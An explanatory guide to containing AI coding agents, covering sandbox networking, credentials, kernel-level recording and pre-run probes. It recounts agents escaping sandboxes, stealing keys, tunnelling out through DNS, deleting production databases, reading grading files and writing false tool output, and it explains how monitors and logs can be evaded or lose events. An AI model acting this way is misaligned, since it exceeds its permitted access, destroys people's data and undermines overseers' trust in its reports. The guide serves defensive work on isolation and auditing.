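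The second network layer, in the cluster around the sandbox, is a backup for the first. If each layer failed independently one time in a hundred, both would fail together one time in ten thousand. But the failures may not be independent when an agent is searching for a way out, and a single administrator credential that controlled both layers would remove most of the benefit. OpenAI therefore also has controls to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network limits or creating new outgoing paths. Given what happened with the load balancers on 19 July, these controls may matter as much as the second layer.

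The cached service deserves the most scrutiny. If the same installation serves stored pages to high-risk workloads and fetches live pages for others, it still has its own internet connection. The boundary then depends on the service always distinguishing the two kinds of workload, much as it once depended on the package service fetching only packages. A separate copy with no outgoing connection would be safer for the high-risk workloads.

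OpenAI tightened its safeguards for more than one reason. Fortune (2026) reports that the company described the new ones as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent. OpenAI had also concluded that Astra, then unreleased, posed a critical cybersecurity risk under the company's own rules.

A gap turned up within weeks, during a training run on 20 September. Crosley quotes OpenAI's report on the run, in which an agent had to answer a question about the author of a blog post. Its search tool returned unrelated results, the offline cache served its web requests, and the proxy blocked its attempt to contact a chatbot. The agent then noticed that the sandbox's name server was resolving outside domain names. It used DNS lookups to send a question to a public chatbot and got a reply, then sent 18 more questions, four of them about ways to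 get wider access.

OpenAI considered this incident much less severe than earlier ones, but it paused other work that involved tools for its most capable models while it checked the fix. The fix was an allowlist for the name server that limits both the names and the types of record that programs can look up. The controls on web requests had worked, but they didn't cover lookups, which travelled separately. A list of everything the sandbox can contact therefore has to include services that engineers think of as basic infrastructure, such as name servers.

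### Should dangerous tests run offline?

After July, some security researchers concluded that filtering was no longer good enough for the most capable models. In IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*, Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos said that such a model belongs in an environment "completely air-gapped away from the internet", with no network link to the outside. Alspach's *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, in a summary hosted by WWT, reports similar arguments from experts interviewed by the trade publication CRN. WWT offers a testing centre of its own. In Gold's *What went wrong*, Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said that companies might have to fly engineers to a data centre to connect to the test network on site, and that companies should be able to cut off a model's network access by hand.

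Some evaluators disagree. Dan Lahav runs Irregular, the company whose misconfigured environments put other tests online. He told Insurance Journal (*AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks*, 2026) that testers need to get "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario" to measure a model's abilities. He and others suggest that certain models may need controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet. Irregular sells such tests, so it has an interest in the answer, as WWT does.

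An air gap would have protected Hugging Face, because without a link from the package service to the internet, the agents could not have used that service's flaws to reach anything outside OpenAI. They could still have built their message board and, if the research cluster was on the same side of the gap, attacked it. An air gap limits who can be harmed, but the systems inside it still need to be separated from one another.

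An air gap is also harder to arrange than the term suggests. Somebody has to bring in packages and security updates by hand, and the model has to run inside the gap too. A developer can do this when testing its own model. An outside tester who uses the model through the developer's online service would need either a copy of the model, which is among the developer's most closely guarded files, or a test site on the developer's premises. Otherwise one link has to stay open to reach the model. Irregular's tests show that an environment meant to be offline can still be connected to the internet. It is much easier to verify that a cable is missing than that a setting is correct, which is the best reason to take Ji's suggestion seriously despite its inconvenience.

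The case for realism depends on what a test is meant to measure. ExploitGym tests whether a model can exploit a particular piece of software, and OpenAI ran it without direct internet access. Getting online made the measurement worse, because an agent that finds an answer elsewhere has not shown that it can do the task. AISI had a better reason to allow internet access, because human attackers download tools. But OpenAI (2026) notes that its model did not need the unsanctioned actions it took in that exercise to complete it. AISI could also supply a large collection of tools and a stored copy of the relevant websites.

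Tests that use stored copies can't measure how well a model finds and combines live services that the testers never thought of. In July, OpenAI's agents carried data out of Hugging Face by chaining a public web-testing service and a service that takes screenshots of web pages. A closed exercise with a few simulated companies would probably have missed that ability. Developers use test results to decide how strong a model's safeguards should be, so a score that is too low could lead them to release a model that is more dangerous than they realise.

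That is a real drawback. Its size is unknown, but evaluators could measure it by running a weaker model on the same exercise with live access and with a stored copy, then comparing the results. Until they do, whoever wants the connection should have to justify it, because a mistake could harm outsiders who never agreed to the test. Federico Charosky of the security company Quorum Cyber told Insurance Journal that models are already being tested on the internet, "intentionally or not", but past accidents are a better reason to check the isolation than to give it up.

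Lahav proposes controlled access, a compromise whose safety depends on how well the access is controlled. In an essay that Crosley quotes, Green argues that somebody has to inspect the traffic through the one open connection, and that there is too much of it for people to read. A model would have to do it, and the testers would then have to trust that model. Green also thinks that AI companies have done containment so badly that nobody can yet tell whether good containment would work. Both points are reasons to start with a closed environment and open it only for a named ability that a stored copy cannot test, with a list of permitted operations at each site. OpenAI has adopted a similar rule for live fetching in its own research and has promised to review how it assesses outside testers' requests for internet access.

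## Credentials and access to production systems

A network allowlist controls which systems an agent can contact. What those systems then do for the agent depends on the credentials (passwords, keys or tokens) that its requests carry. A company's database server, for example, may accept connections from every office computer but delete a table only for an administrator. The agent's processes, P, need both contact and authority:

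```
P can perform operation o on system s
  =  P can send requests to s                         (contact)
     AND P can use a credential that s accepts for o  (authority)
```

P's authority comes from every credential its processes can use, whether or not anybody supplied it for the task. If allows(k) is the set of operations that credential k permits, then

```
auth(P) = allows(k₁) ∪ allows(k₂) ∪ …   for every credential P can use
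```

Giving an agent a key with limited permissions achieves little if it can read a file containing a more powerful one. An agent can stay within its limits on files, processes, network destinations and time and still destroy live data by sending one valid request to a permitted service.

### Three deletions of live data

Engineers call the systems that customers rely on "production", and they try out changes on separate copies, often called development or staging.

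In July 2025 an agent from Replit, a platform for building and hosting software, deleted the live database of a web app it was building for the investor Jason Lemkin. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* recounts that Lemkin had built the whole app on Replit, including its database. He had ordered a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change, but the platform did not enforce the freeze or keep development work away from live data. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told Lemkin he could not roll back the deletion, but he recovered the data himself. Replit responded by separating development and production databases automatically, improving its rollback system and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan.

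On 26 February 2026, Claude Code deleted the live systems of DataTalks.Club, a community that runs data courses. Alexey Grigorev, who built it, describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He was using Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud systems and records the ones it manages in a state file. He had put a new website into the same Terraform setup as the course platform, against Claude's advice, to save perhaps $5–10 a month. He had also moved to a new laptop that didn't have the state file, so Terraform found no record of the existing systems and began creating duplicates.

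Grigorev asked Claude to delete only the duplicates. He then copied the old state file over, which listed the course platform. Claude replaced the current state file with it and ran `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything the file lists. Claude's credentials covered both projects, so the command removed two and a half years of coursework and the automatic backups. Amazon, the cloud provider, restored the database a day later from a copy that Grigorev could not see. He now keeps backups outside Terraform's control, tests every night that one can be restored, and no longer lets agents run Terraform commands.

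Two months later the Cursor agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, some of those companies could not find records for customers arriving to pick up their cars. Jacobs writes in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that the agent had run into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The agent later said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment, though a model's explanation of its own conduct is weak evidence.

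The agent had found a token for Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, quoted by The Daily WTF, said he had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete volumes. Railway's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, confirms that the token was long-lived and covered the entire account. Railway has since recovered all the data.

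Newer models still make this kind of mistake. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, Antipov (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data.

### Separate accounts and narrower keys

An operator can open one account for testing and another for production, so that the production account rejects every key from the test account. If an agent with only a test key mistakes production for staging, it then gets an error message instead of deleting something. Labelling systems "staging" and "production" inside one account does not provide this protection, because the provider may accept the same key for both. Grigorev is considering separate accounts for his new project. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he argues that limiting access matters more than trying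 to block every dangerous command.

When a task requires access to production, the operator can issue a key limited to that task, and the receiving system checks each request against the key's permissions. Railway offers tokens for a whole account, a workspace, or a single project and environment. By Abdelwahab's description, these levels limit where a token works but don't restrict what it can do there. Crane needed a token that could only change domains, because even one limited to PocketOS's production environment might have deleted the volume.

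The system that issues a key can also make it short-lived by setting an expiry time, after which the receiving system refuses it. If Crane's token had expired once he finished with the domains, it would have been useless to the agent that found it. But expiry doesn't limit the damage while a key is valid, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

Making credentials expire quickly also gives no protection once an attacker has the signing key, the secret a service uses to create valid credentials. OpenAI's agents stole the package service's signing key on 13 July. Six days later, agents in a separate run found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to make themselves a new administrator credential. After such a theft, responders have to replace the signing key as well as revoke the credentials made with it.

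### One credential for many agents

Until early July, many of OpenAI's research workloads shared a credential for the package service. Sharing a credential avoids creating and revoking a key for each run, but it gives every workload the same permissions, whatever its task requires. Agents that needed only to install packages could also write files.

On 26 June, agents in a cybersecurity test found a flaw in how a service renewed credentials and used it to turn a credential shared among workloads into an administrator's. Any other workload with that credential could have started the same attack. After one agent created a new administrator account, withdrawing the shared credential alone would no longer have shut the agents out. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face had a similar weakness, since one shared credential carried the highest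 rights over a cluster.

Sharing credentials also makes logs less useful. A service's log usually identifies the sender of a request by its credential, so if many runs share one, the log shows that one of them wrote a file but not which one. OpenAI lists insufficient attribution among the risks its network controls were supposed to address.

OpenAI removed the shared credential on 5 and 6 July, but this did not give each run its own. On 9 July, the rebuilt service issued anonymous access tokens valid for a year. The agents chose their own names on the new message board, and Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on transcripts to trace messages to the agents that wrote them. The researchers first took "PHASEONE", part of two agents' names, for a project stage, and discovered the mistake only during their third visit to OpenAI.

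If each run has its own key, the key identifies which run produced each log entry, as long as no other run uses it. OpenAI's agents passed stolen credentials to one another. If an agent passes on its own key, the recipient's actions will appear in the log under the wrong run.

The problem also arises on a single laptop when an agent uses the developer's credentials. Docker notes that the agent then has no identity of its own, so no one can give it tighter permissions or a separate audit trail.

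### Keeping the key outside the sandbox

If an agent can read a key, the key may end up in its code or in a log. Docker cites a study of public code in which the security company GitGuardian found that about 3.2% of AI-assisted commits (saved sets of changes) leaked a secret, compared with a baseline of 1.5%.

A credential proxy lets the agent use a key without ever holding it. A careful version works like this:

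1. A program in the sandbox sends a request without the real key.
2. The proxy, which runs outside the sandbox, checks the destination and operation against the list for this run.
3. The proxy adds the key for that destination and forwards the request.
4. It records the run, the operation and the outcome, then returns the response to the program.

Docker's sandboxes use a proxy on the host to add the keys for AI services. The keys never enter the virtual machine unless the user puts them there.

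The proxy must send each key only to the system it belongs to, or a program could direct a request to a server it controls and collect the key there. It should also remove the key from any response that repeats it. OpenAI reports that its agents captured some credentials because a service included them in its responses.

Keeping a key outside the sandbox doesn't stop the agent from misusing whatever the key permits. Docker acknowledges this problem with SSH keys, which developers use to log in to other machines and sign code. The private key stays on the host, but any process in the sandbox can request a login or signature with it. If a proxy had added PocketOS's account-wide token to every request to Railway, the agent's request would still have deleted the volume.

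A proxy does prevent the agent from copying the key, posting it for other agents or using it after the run. It can also permit less than the key does:

```
operations available through the proxy = allows(k) ∩ rules
```

The intersection (∩) contains only the operations that both the key and the proxy's rules allow. A proxy rule permitting only domain changes would have blocked the PocketOS deletion despite the token's wide scope. Narrowing the key too is still better, because the service's own check then remains if the proxy's rules are wrong.

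Some harmful actions will pass both checks. An agent assigned to correct customer records can make the wrong corrections, and OpenAI's agents posted messages using only the permission needed to install packages. Neither a narrow key nor a proxy can remove risks that come with the task. Where the possible damage is serious, the protected system should require approval or make the action reversible.

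### Approval by the protected system

Railway's website held deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them. The PocketOS agent bypassed this delay by sending its request to Railway's API, which deleted the volume immediately. Railway now applies the same delay to API deletions. An approval prompt in an agent's harness has the same weakness, because it covers only the requests that the harness recognises. The check is better placed in the protected system, which receives every request.

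To enforce approval, the system should let the agent propose a change with its credential but not carry it out. The system stores the exact proposal, shows it to a person with a different credential, and makes only that change once the person agrees. Deletion protection prevents accidents, but it is weaker if the agent can turn it off, because an agent that treats it as an obstacle may remove it. Grigorev enabled it both in Terraform and at Amazon, but acknowledges that somebody can still remove it from the command line.

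The person approving a change also needs to see what it will affect. Grigorev saw Claude's message that it would run `terraform destroy` and let Claude continue because the explanation sounded logical. A list of the systems about to be deleted would have included his production database. He now reviews Terraform's plan and runs the commands himself.

Amazon added human review after its coding agent Kiro deleted a production environment in December 2025, causing a 13-hour outage. Docker, citing the Financial Times, reports that Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it and that nobody else had to approve the change. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role and said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. That risk is a good reason to enforce approval in the production system itself, where it applies to both people and agents.

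A delay on deletions does not help when an agent overwrites data. In *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, Railway user denseflux reports that an agent connected a new service to the production database by mistake and overwrote it. The user had no backup. Backups protect against both deletion and overwriting, but only if the agent's credentials do not allow it to delete them.

### Credentials for the repair job

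The repair agent needs very few credentials, and only one of them has to work outside its sandbox.

| Credential | Does the agent need it? | Where to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Key for the model provider | No, only the harness does | With the harness, outside the sandbox |
| Key for the package mirror | Yes, for downloads | In the proxy, with a separate read-only key for each run that expires after 30 minutes |
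| Password for a test database | Only if the tests use a database | In the sandbox, where it opens a temporary database of invented data |
| Key for uploading code to the team's repository | No, the developer uploads the change after reviewing it | With the developer, outside the sandbox |
| Production passwords and cloud keys | No | In a separate store that the agent cannot read or contact |

The test password can stay in the sandbox because it gives access to nothing of value. If the project's `.env` file contains a production password, the operator has to move the file before the run, because the agent can read everything in W. Giving the agent a private copy of the project instead may not hide the file. Docker warns that its copying mode leaves the original folder readable, including any `.env` file.

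The boundary now has a fifth condition, auth(P) ⊆ A, where A is the set of operations the agent's credentials are allowed to authorise. For the repair job, A contains downloading packages from the mirror and, if the tests need it, changing the temporary database. To check the condition, the operator has to list every credential that P can read or use through a proxy, then find out what each one permits. A key's intended purpose is not enough to establish this. Crane knew that his token existed but did not know that it could delete a volume.

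## Where to record what an agent does

The repair job's boundary now has five conditions, covering writes, reads, network destinations, time, and the operations that credentials authorise. To check whether the job stayed within them, the operator needs a record of each kind of effect. This takes more than one observation point, because only some effects pass through any given point.

### Six observation points

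| Observation point | What it records | What it misses | Who could alter the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The model's messages, tool calls and tool results | What the programs behind a tool call did | Anyone who can write to the harness's storage |
| Harness log | Retries, time-outs, approvals and container restarts | What the programs behind a tool call did | Any tool or skill that runs with the harness's permissions |
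| System calls | Processes, file accesses and connections, and whether each attempt succeeded | The purpose of an action, and the contents of encrypted traffic | Anyone with administrator rights over that kernel |
| Virtual machine's host | The machine's running time, resource use, and disk and network traffic | Which program inside caused an effect | The host's administrators, or a program that has escaped onto the host |
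| Network gateway | The address and volume of each connection and, if a proxy decrypts the traffic, the operation | Files, local processes, and traffic that takes another route | The gateway's administrators, or an agent that has taken it over |
| Contacted service | The operations it carried out and the credential that came with each | Everything the agent did elsewhere | The service's administrators, or an agent with stolen administrator rights |

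The same program produces the transcript and the harness log, but a transcript is a conversation and can be a poor record of execution. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that appears to send a payment instruction twice. The transcript may contain two calls and two results without showing whether the payment went out twice or one payment left two entries. A harness log can distinguish these cases if it gives each call an identifier and records every start, retry and finish under it. The session log described in *Agentic process evidence* (2026), for example, records a tool call and its completion as separate events with the same identifier. A transcript can also undercount executions, as in Inspect, where automatic retries can run a command three times for a single call in the transcript.

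A harness log should also keep each tool's output as it arrived, because the harness may shorten or reformat it before the model receives it. *Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems* (2026) traced 51 effects of security flaws in software that agents use. The model received recognisable signs of 32. Signs of another 15 appeared in the tool's result but disappeared when the harness processed it, so only a log of the unprocessed result would have preserved them. The last four left no sign in the tool's result, so an investigator would have needed to monitor the system below the harness to find them.

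Records of what an agent does are safer on the host of a virtual machine than inside the machine itself, but they are less detailed. The host handles the virtual machine's disk as one large block of data, and it is hard to tell from the host which program changed it. The operator can find out which files changed by comparing copies of the disk from before and after a run. But this method misses all reads, and Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* that an attacker can act between two copies without leaving a trace in either.

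The repair job's proxy at the network gateway can log each package the agent downloads, while the kernel records only a connection to the proxy. This difference matters more when an agent uses a powerful credential. A kernel record of the PocketOS deletion would have shown an encrypted connection to Railway, and only Railway could have recorded that the request deleted a volume.

A service the agent contacts may also belong to another organisation, which puts its logs further from the agent's reach. Hugging Face told OpenAI that it had found the hostname of OpenAI's package service during its investigation, which helped OpenAI connect the two incidents. But the operator has to ask for these logs and may not know which organisations to ask.

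### One tool call in two records

Suppose the operator has forgotten to move the project's `.env` file, which contains a production password, and the repair agent runs `make test`. The table shows the transcript next to a simplified kernel record of the same call.

| Transcript | Process tree | File events | Network events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call: `make test` | The shell starts `make` | `make` reads the build steps | None |
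| | `make` starts `build.sh` | The script reads its own file | None |
| | `build.sh` starts `codegen` | `codegen` reads `schema.json` and `.env`, then writes `types.py` | `codegen` tries to connect to 203.0.113.40, and the sandbox refuses |
| | `build.sh` starts `cache-server` | `cache-server` writes to `build/cache` | None |
| | `make` starts the test runner | The test runner reads the project and system libraries | None |
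| Result: 14 tests passed, exit code 0 | `cache-server` is still running | | |

The transcript doesn't show that `codegen` read `.env`, the file containing the password, and then tried to contact an address outside N. Reading the file broke neither file condition, because `.env` is in W, but leaving the password there had already broken the condition on credentials. The sandbox blocked the connection, so nothing left the machine. The transcript could have been the same if the connection had succeeded.

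*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar pair of records. In the transcript, an agent runs one script, which finishes normally. The system calls show that a program started by the script opened a private key and connected to an outside server. AgentSpy records the system calls and network traffic of an agent and all its subprocesses. Bühler and colleagues used it on 88 combinations of task and model in which the agent had passed every test in all three runs. In 16 of these, they found that the agent had done something unrelated to its task, and in six, that it had read the files used to grade it.

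A kernel record shows what a program did but not why. It would contain the same events whether `codegen` was stealing the password or just reads every settings file when it starts and sends usage statistics to its maker. The transcript might show that the agent had earlier installed `codegen` because of a planted instruction, or that the developer's own build script had always required it. An investigator needs both records to tell these cases apart.

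A complete list of effects can also contain a harmful one that looks ordinary. Bühler and colleagues planted malicious instructions in skills, and the agent carried them out in 18 of 25 runs. Fixed rules that checked the system calls flagged 14 of those 18 runs, with no false alarms. In the other four, the agent had changed the project's Git settings so that a later upload could go to the wrong server. The change was a permitted write inside the workspace, so it matched none of the rules.

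### How eBPF records an event

Many recent recorders for Linux use eBPF, a system for running small programs inside the kernel. Engineers first built its predecessor to filter network packets, but eBPF programs can now respond to many kinds of event. A recorder for the repair job would work as follows:

1. An administrator submits a program to the kernel. The verifier, a part of the kernel, analyses the program and rejects it unless it can establish that the program will finish and will use memory safely.
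2. The kernel attaches the program to a hook, a point in the kernel's own code that it passes through when, for example, a process starts, opens a file or makes a connection.
3. When `codegen` reaches that point, the kernel runs the program, which notes the process, its control group, and the file or address involved. Tables called maps keep information between events, such as which processes descend from the agent.
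4. The program places the record in a ring buffer, a fixed area of memory that an ordinary program outside the kernel reads and copies to storage.

Recording in the kernel requires no changes to `codegen`, which cannot bypass the recorder because it needs the kernel to open a file or a connection. The record's accuracy still depends on which hooks the recorder uses. A hook at the start of a system call captures what the program requested but not whether the kernel carried it out, so the recorder needs a second hook at the end.

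A recorder can also log the wrong file name. A program passes the kernel a pointer to the name in the program's own memory, and the name may change after the recorder reads it but before the kernel uses it. This is the same time-of-check to time-of-use flaw that affects path checks in a harness. Houssel and colleagues found that 282 of 407 Linux system calls (69%) take at least one pointer into the calling program's memory. In 96 of them, a pointer leads to a file name or another file identifier.

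They recommend the hooks that Linux provides for its security modules, which run after the kernel has made its own copy of the information. A recorder placed last among these modules runs only for operations that the others have allowed, so it doesn't need a second hook to determine the outcome. This works for recording what happened, but Landlock is itself a security module, so a recorder placed after it misses the accesses that Landlock refuses. An operator who wants to know about blocked attempts has to record them separately.

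The recorder can also attach to a single control group, so the kernel runs it only for processes in that group. Houssel and colleagues found that a recorder attached this way used an extra 0.45% of processor time in a test that started many processes, 0.69% in a network test and 7.89% in a test that wrote 50,000 files.

An eBPF program records events only in the kernel that runs it. If the agent works in a microVM, a recorder on the host records the hypervisor's system calls, not the agent's. To record the agent's calls, the operator has to run a recorder in the microVM's kernel and send its records out of the microVM.

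### Linking an event to the agent's action

A build can produce thousands of events, and a list of them does not show which model reply set them off. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, join the two kinds of record. Their system attaches eBPF programs to the encryption library that the harness uses, which lets it read the harness's messages to the model provider before encryption and the replies after decryption. Other eBPF programs record processes, files and connections. AgentSight then links an event to a reply using three clues:

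- the process descends from the agent;
- the event happened soon after the reply, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds;
- a command, file name or address in the reply also appears in the event.

In the repair job, all three clues would link the start of `make` to the reply containing `make test`. The link to `codegen` would depend mainly on descent, because the reply doesn't mention `codegen` or `.env`, and the build might take several seconds to reach `codegen`.

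A second language model reads the joined record and looks for signs of trouble. In one demonstration, a web page with hidden instructions led an agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight collected 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model identified an attack. In another demonstration, it found an agent repeating the same failed search, and in a third, it found delays among six agents working on one project. These demonstrations show that the method can work, but not how often it detects problems. Bühler and colleagues warn that text planted in a tool's output can mislead a model that reads the record.

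Descent and timing both fail when an agent writes a file that an unrelated program uses much later. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, address this by having the kernel mark files as well as processes. If m(x) is 1 when x has a connection to the agent and 0 otherwise, their rules are approximately:

```
p starts q:          m(q) = m(p)
p writes file f:     m(f) = m(f) OR m(p)
p reads file f:      m(p) = m(p) OR m(f)
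q, a child of p,
ends:                m(p) = m(p) OR m(q)
```

If `codegen` writes `types.py` and the developer's editor opens it the next day, the editor acquires the mark. Agent-Warden also records each step, so an investigator can trace the mark back to the agent's process. The last rule marks too much by design, since a parent process receives the mark even if it ignores everything its child did.

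Cui and colleagues tested a chain in which an agent's script wrote and renamed a file, and an independent program then read it. Langfuse, a tool that records what applications report about themselves, couldn't follow the chain past the file. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, which covered two types of processor and two ways of storing the marks. But its developers designed the chain to exercise their rules, so the test shows that the software gives repeatable results but provides little evidence of how it handles unfamiliar behaviour. Agent-Warden also doesn't record network connections, files that a program maps directly into memory, or operations through a newer Linux interface called io_uring. In the worked example, it would record that `codegen` read `.env` but miss the attempted connection.

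Agent-Warden's mark connects an event to the agent as a whole. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead assigns a number to each interaction with the model. It reads the model traffic at the encryption library, as AgentSight does, then passes the number from a process to its children, to any file the process writes, and to any program that later opens or runs that file. Network sockets also carry the number. Each independent prompt gets a new number linked to the old one, because otherwise one widely used file could gradually merge every interaction into a single chain.

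In one test, an agent created a scheduled job that later opened a connection to an attacker's address. The system's scheduler started the job, so it did not descend from the agent, but the number on the agent's files linked it to the original request. In the other test, an agent wrote a harmful instruction into a file, and an agent in a later session followed it. Bao and colleagues argue that AgentSight would miss both links, but they have not yet compared the systems directly on such cases or measured how often AgentLoupe makes false links or misses real ones.

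| | AgentSight | Agent-Warden | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it link an event to? | A model reply, using clues | The agent, through marked processes and files | One numbered model interaction |
| Does the link survive a hand-over through a file to an unrelated program? | No | Yes, while the kernel keeps the file's entry in memory | Yes |
| Does it record network connections? | Yes | No | Yes |
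| How much did it slow the work? | 0.4–4.9% on three coding tasks, three runs each | 0.2–3.5% on an artificial load, 90 rounds | 4.5–8.0% on three coding tasks, five runs each |

The slowdowns were measured on different machines and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Bao and colleagues found that AgentSight slowed their own tasks by 1.7–4.5%. Bühler and colleagues found no significant slowdown from AgentSpy, but with ten runs in each condition they could have detected only a large one. Few operators would notice any of these slowdowns, since an agent's running time varies much more from run to run.

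AgentSight and AgentLoupe also need the harness and the agent's programs to share a kernel. If the programs run inside a microVM and the harness runs outside it, the kernel inside never handles the model traffic. The harness can then link events to tool calls itself by having each call run in its own control group and logging the group's number next to the call's identifier. Every event from `cache-server` would carry the group number of the `make test` call that started the server, even after the call had ended. This method would not follow files to unrelated programs, but it doesn't rely on guesses about timing.

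Accurate times are still useful for joining records from different places. The transcripts that OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the researchers had to reconstruct the order of events across more than a thousand transcripts.

### Keeping records out of the agent's reach

An agent's own log is often the easiest record to change. Pirch and colleagues found that most agents log to a simple text file that a malicious skill or tool can overwrite. They recommend letting only the harness write to the log and using storage where entries can be added but not changed. Linux can make a file append-only, but an administrator can undo the setting, so it protects the log only from programs without administrator rights.

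A kernel recorder has the same weakness at a higher level. AgentSpy runs its recorders inside the agent's microVM and copies the results out when the run ends, so an agent that became root in the microVM could alter the results before they are copied. This concern is realistic because agents in OpenAI's incident became root in their sandbox's virtual machine and, on 19 July, used a publicly known kernel flaw to escape from a container to the machine beneath it.

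The recorder should therefore send each event off the machine to a separate store as it happens. Its credential should let it add entries but not read, change or delete them. If the agent takes over the recorder halfway through a run, the earlier entries remain safe, and investigators know to distrust the later ones. The principle predates AI agents. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) points to NIST SP 800-53, a US security standard that calls for protecting audit records from unauthorised modification and deletion.

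Many proposed logs for agents use a hash chain, in which each entry includes a short fingerprint calculated from the previous entry. Changing an old entry breaks every later link, so the change is easy to detect if somebody else holds a copy of the latest fingerprint. This protects the record's integrity, meaning that nobody can change its entries unnoticed, but it doesn't ensure that the record is complete, because an event that was never logged breaks no link. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a system built on such chains, states that completeness is not one of its goals.

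*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that a harness kept about itself. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the harness revealed all 28.

A log entry can also be false when it is first written, even if nobody alters it later. Wijk and colleagues found that over 7% of the transcripts they examined from the Hugging Face incident contained deliberately false tool output. They saw no agent succeed in changing the underlying logs, but their statement covers only 7 to 13 July, and they could not rule out having missed a change. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. That is hard to reconcile with the false output unless OpenAI meant only changes made after an entry was written. Either way, the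 operator needs a second record of what each command did, because protecting the transcript does not keep false output from being written to it.

### Counting lost events

A recorder can also lose events without any interference, because its ring buffer fills up if programs produce events faster than the reader empties it. *WOOTdroid* (2026), which describes a recorder for Android phones, warns that some systems then silently overwrite the oldest entries. Losing a single connection event can hide where a suspicious download came from.

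Houssel and colleagues measured such losses by running workloads in which they knew how many events to expect:

```
share lost = 1 − (events recorded / events expected)
```

If a test starts 50,000 processes and the log contains 2,000 of them, the recorder has lost 96%. Four research tools that build graphs of cause and effect from events lost between 90% and 100% in most tests. A fifth, eAudit, lost nothing, although it monitored more kinds of event than the others. It writes a plain stream of system calls without building a graph, and gives each processor its own buffer. A recorder can therefore avoid heavy losses by doing little work during the run and leaving the analysis until later.

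These tests were deliberately intense, and an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model produces far fewer events, except during builds, which can start thousands of short processes in a burst. One of the tools that lost more than 90% relies on auditd, Linux's long-standing audit system, which AgentSpy also uses for some of its records. Bühler and colleagues call AgentSpy's evidence complete at the kernel boundary, but their evaluation, which covers detection and slowdown, didn't count lost events. AgentSpy records only the agent's own processes, which should reduce losses, but showing that its records are complete would require counting the events it loses.

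In a real run, nobody knows in advance how many events to expect. The recorder can instead number each event before it enters the buffer, so that a lost event leaves a gap in the sequence, and count the events that did not fit. It should store that count with the record, because otherwise a reader can't tell a quiet period from a full buffer. AgentLoupe similarly captures at most about 128 kilobytes of each model message and flags any it cut short. The operator can also check the recorder before the run with a probe whose expected record is known.

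Comparing two independent records can also reveal gaps in either one. To estimate how much their transcripts left out, Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the actions that posted them. They concluded that the transcripts covered slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts were missing small parts, in some cases because a container had restarted. Similarly, in the repair job, every download that the mirror logs under the run's key should have a matching connection in the kernel's record. If one has no match, either the recorder lost an event or something outside the sandbox used the key.

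## Testing the boundary before a run

Before the repair agent starts, the operator can try a few forbidden actions, called probes, and check that each one fails and appears in the log. Reading the configuration is not enough, because the software that applies it may be faulty. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes such a fault in Anthropic's sandboxing tool. Versions before 0.0.16 did not properly enforce the network restriction when a policy listed no permitted domains, which looks like the strictest setting. A single attempt to contact an outside server would have revealed the fault.

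A rule can also have no effect because nothing enforces it. Kubernetes lets operators write network policies for their containers but leaves enforcement to a separate network plugin. The Kubernetes documentation page *Network Policies* warns that a policy does nothing if no installed component implements it.

Settings that work separately may fail together. *ParseGap* (2026) reports that Codex's read-only sandbox blocked every lasting change to files when tested alone. Once the researchers added rules approving certain commands, some of those commands ran with no sandbox. The operator therefore has to test the whole configuration the agent will use.

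### Testing from the agent's position

A probe's result depends on which account runs it and in what environment. In the sandbox built for *Permission Denied*, the firewall rule applies only to the agent's user account, so a probe run as the administrator would reach the internet even though the agent could not. Missing a real gap is more dangerous than this kind of false alarm. If the harness passes a password to the agent's shell in an environment variable (a named setting that programs inherit), a probe run from the operator's own terminal won't find it.

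The operator should send each probe through the harness as an ordinary tool call, in the container and under the account that the agent will use. A script can supply the calls instead of a language model, and it will repeat them exactly. The probes should cover each tool as well as the shell, since some products don't sandbox their own file tools. If another company runs the environment, the probes have to run there. A single request from inside Irregular's test environments to a server that Anthropic owned would have shown that the environments were online.

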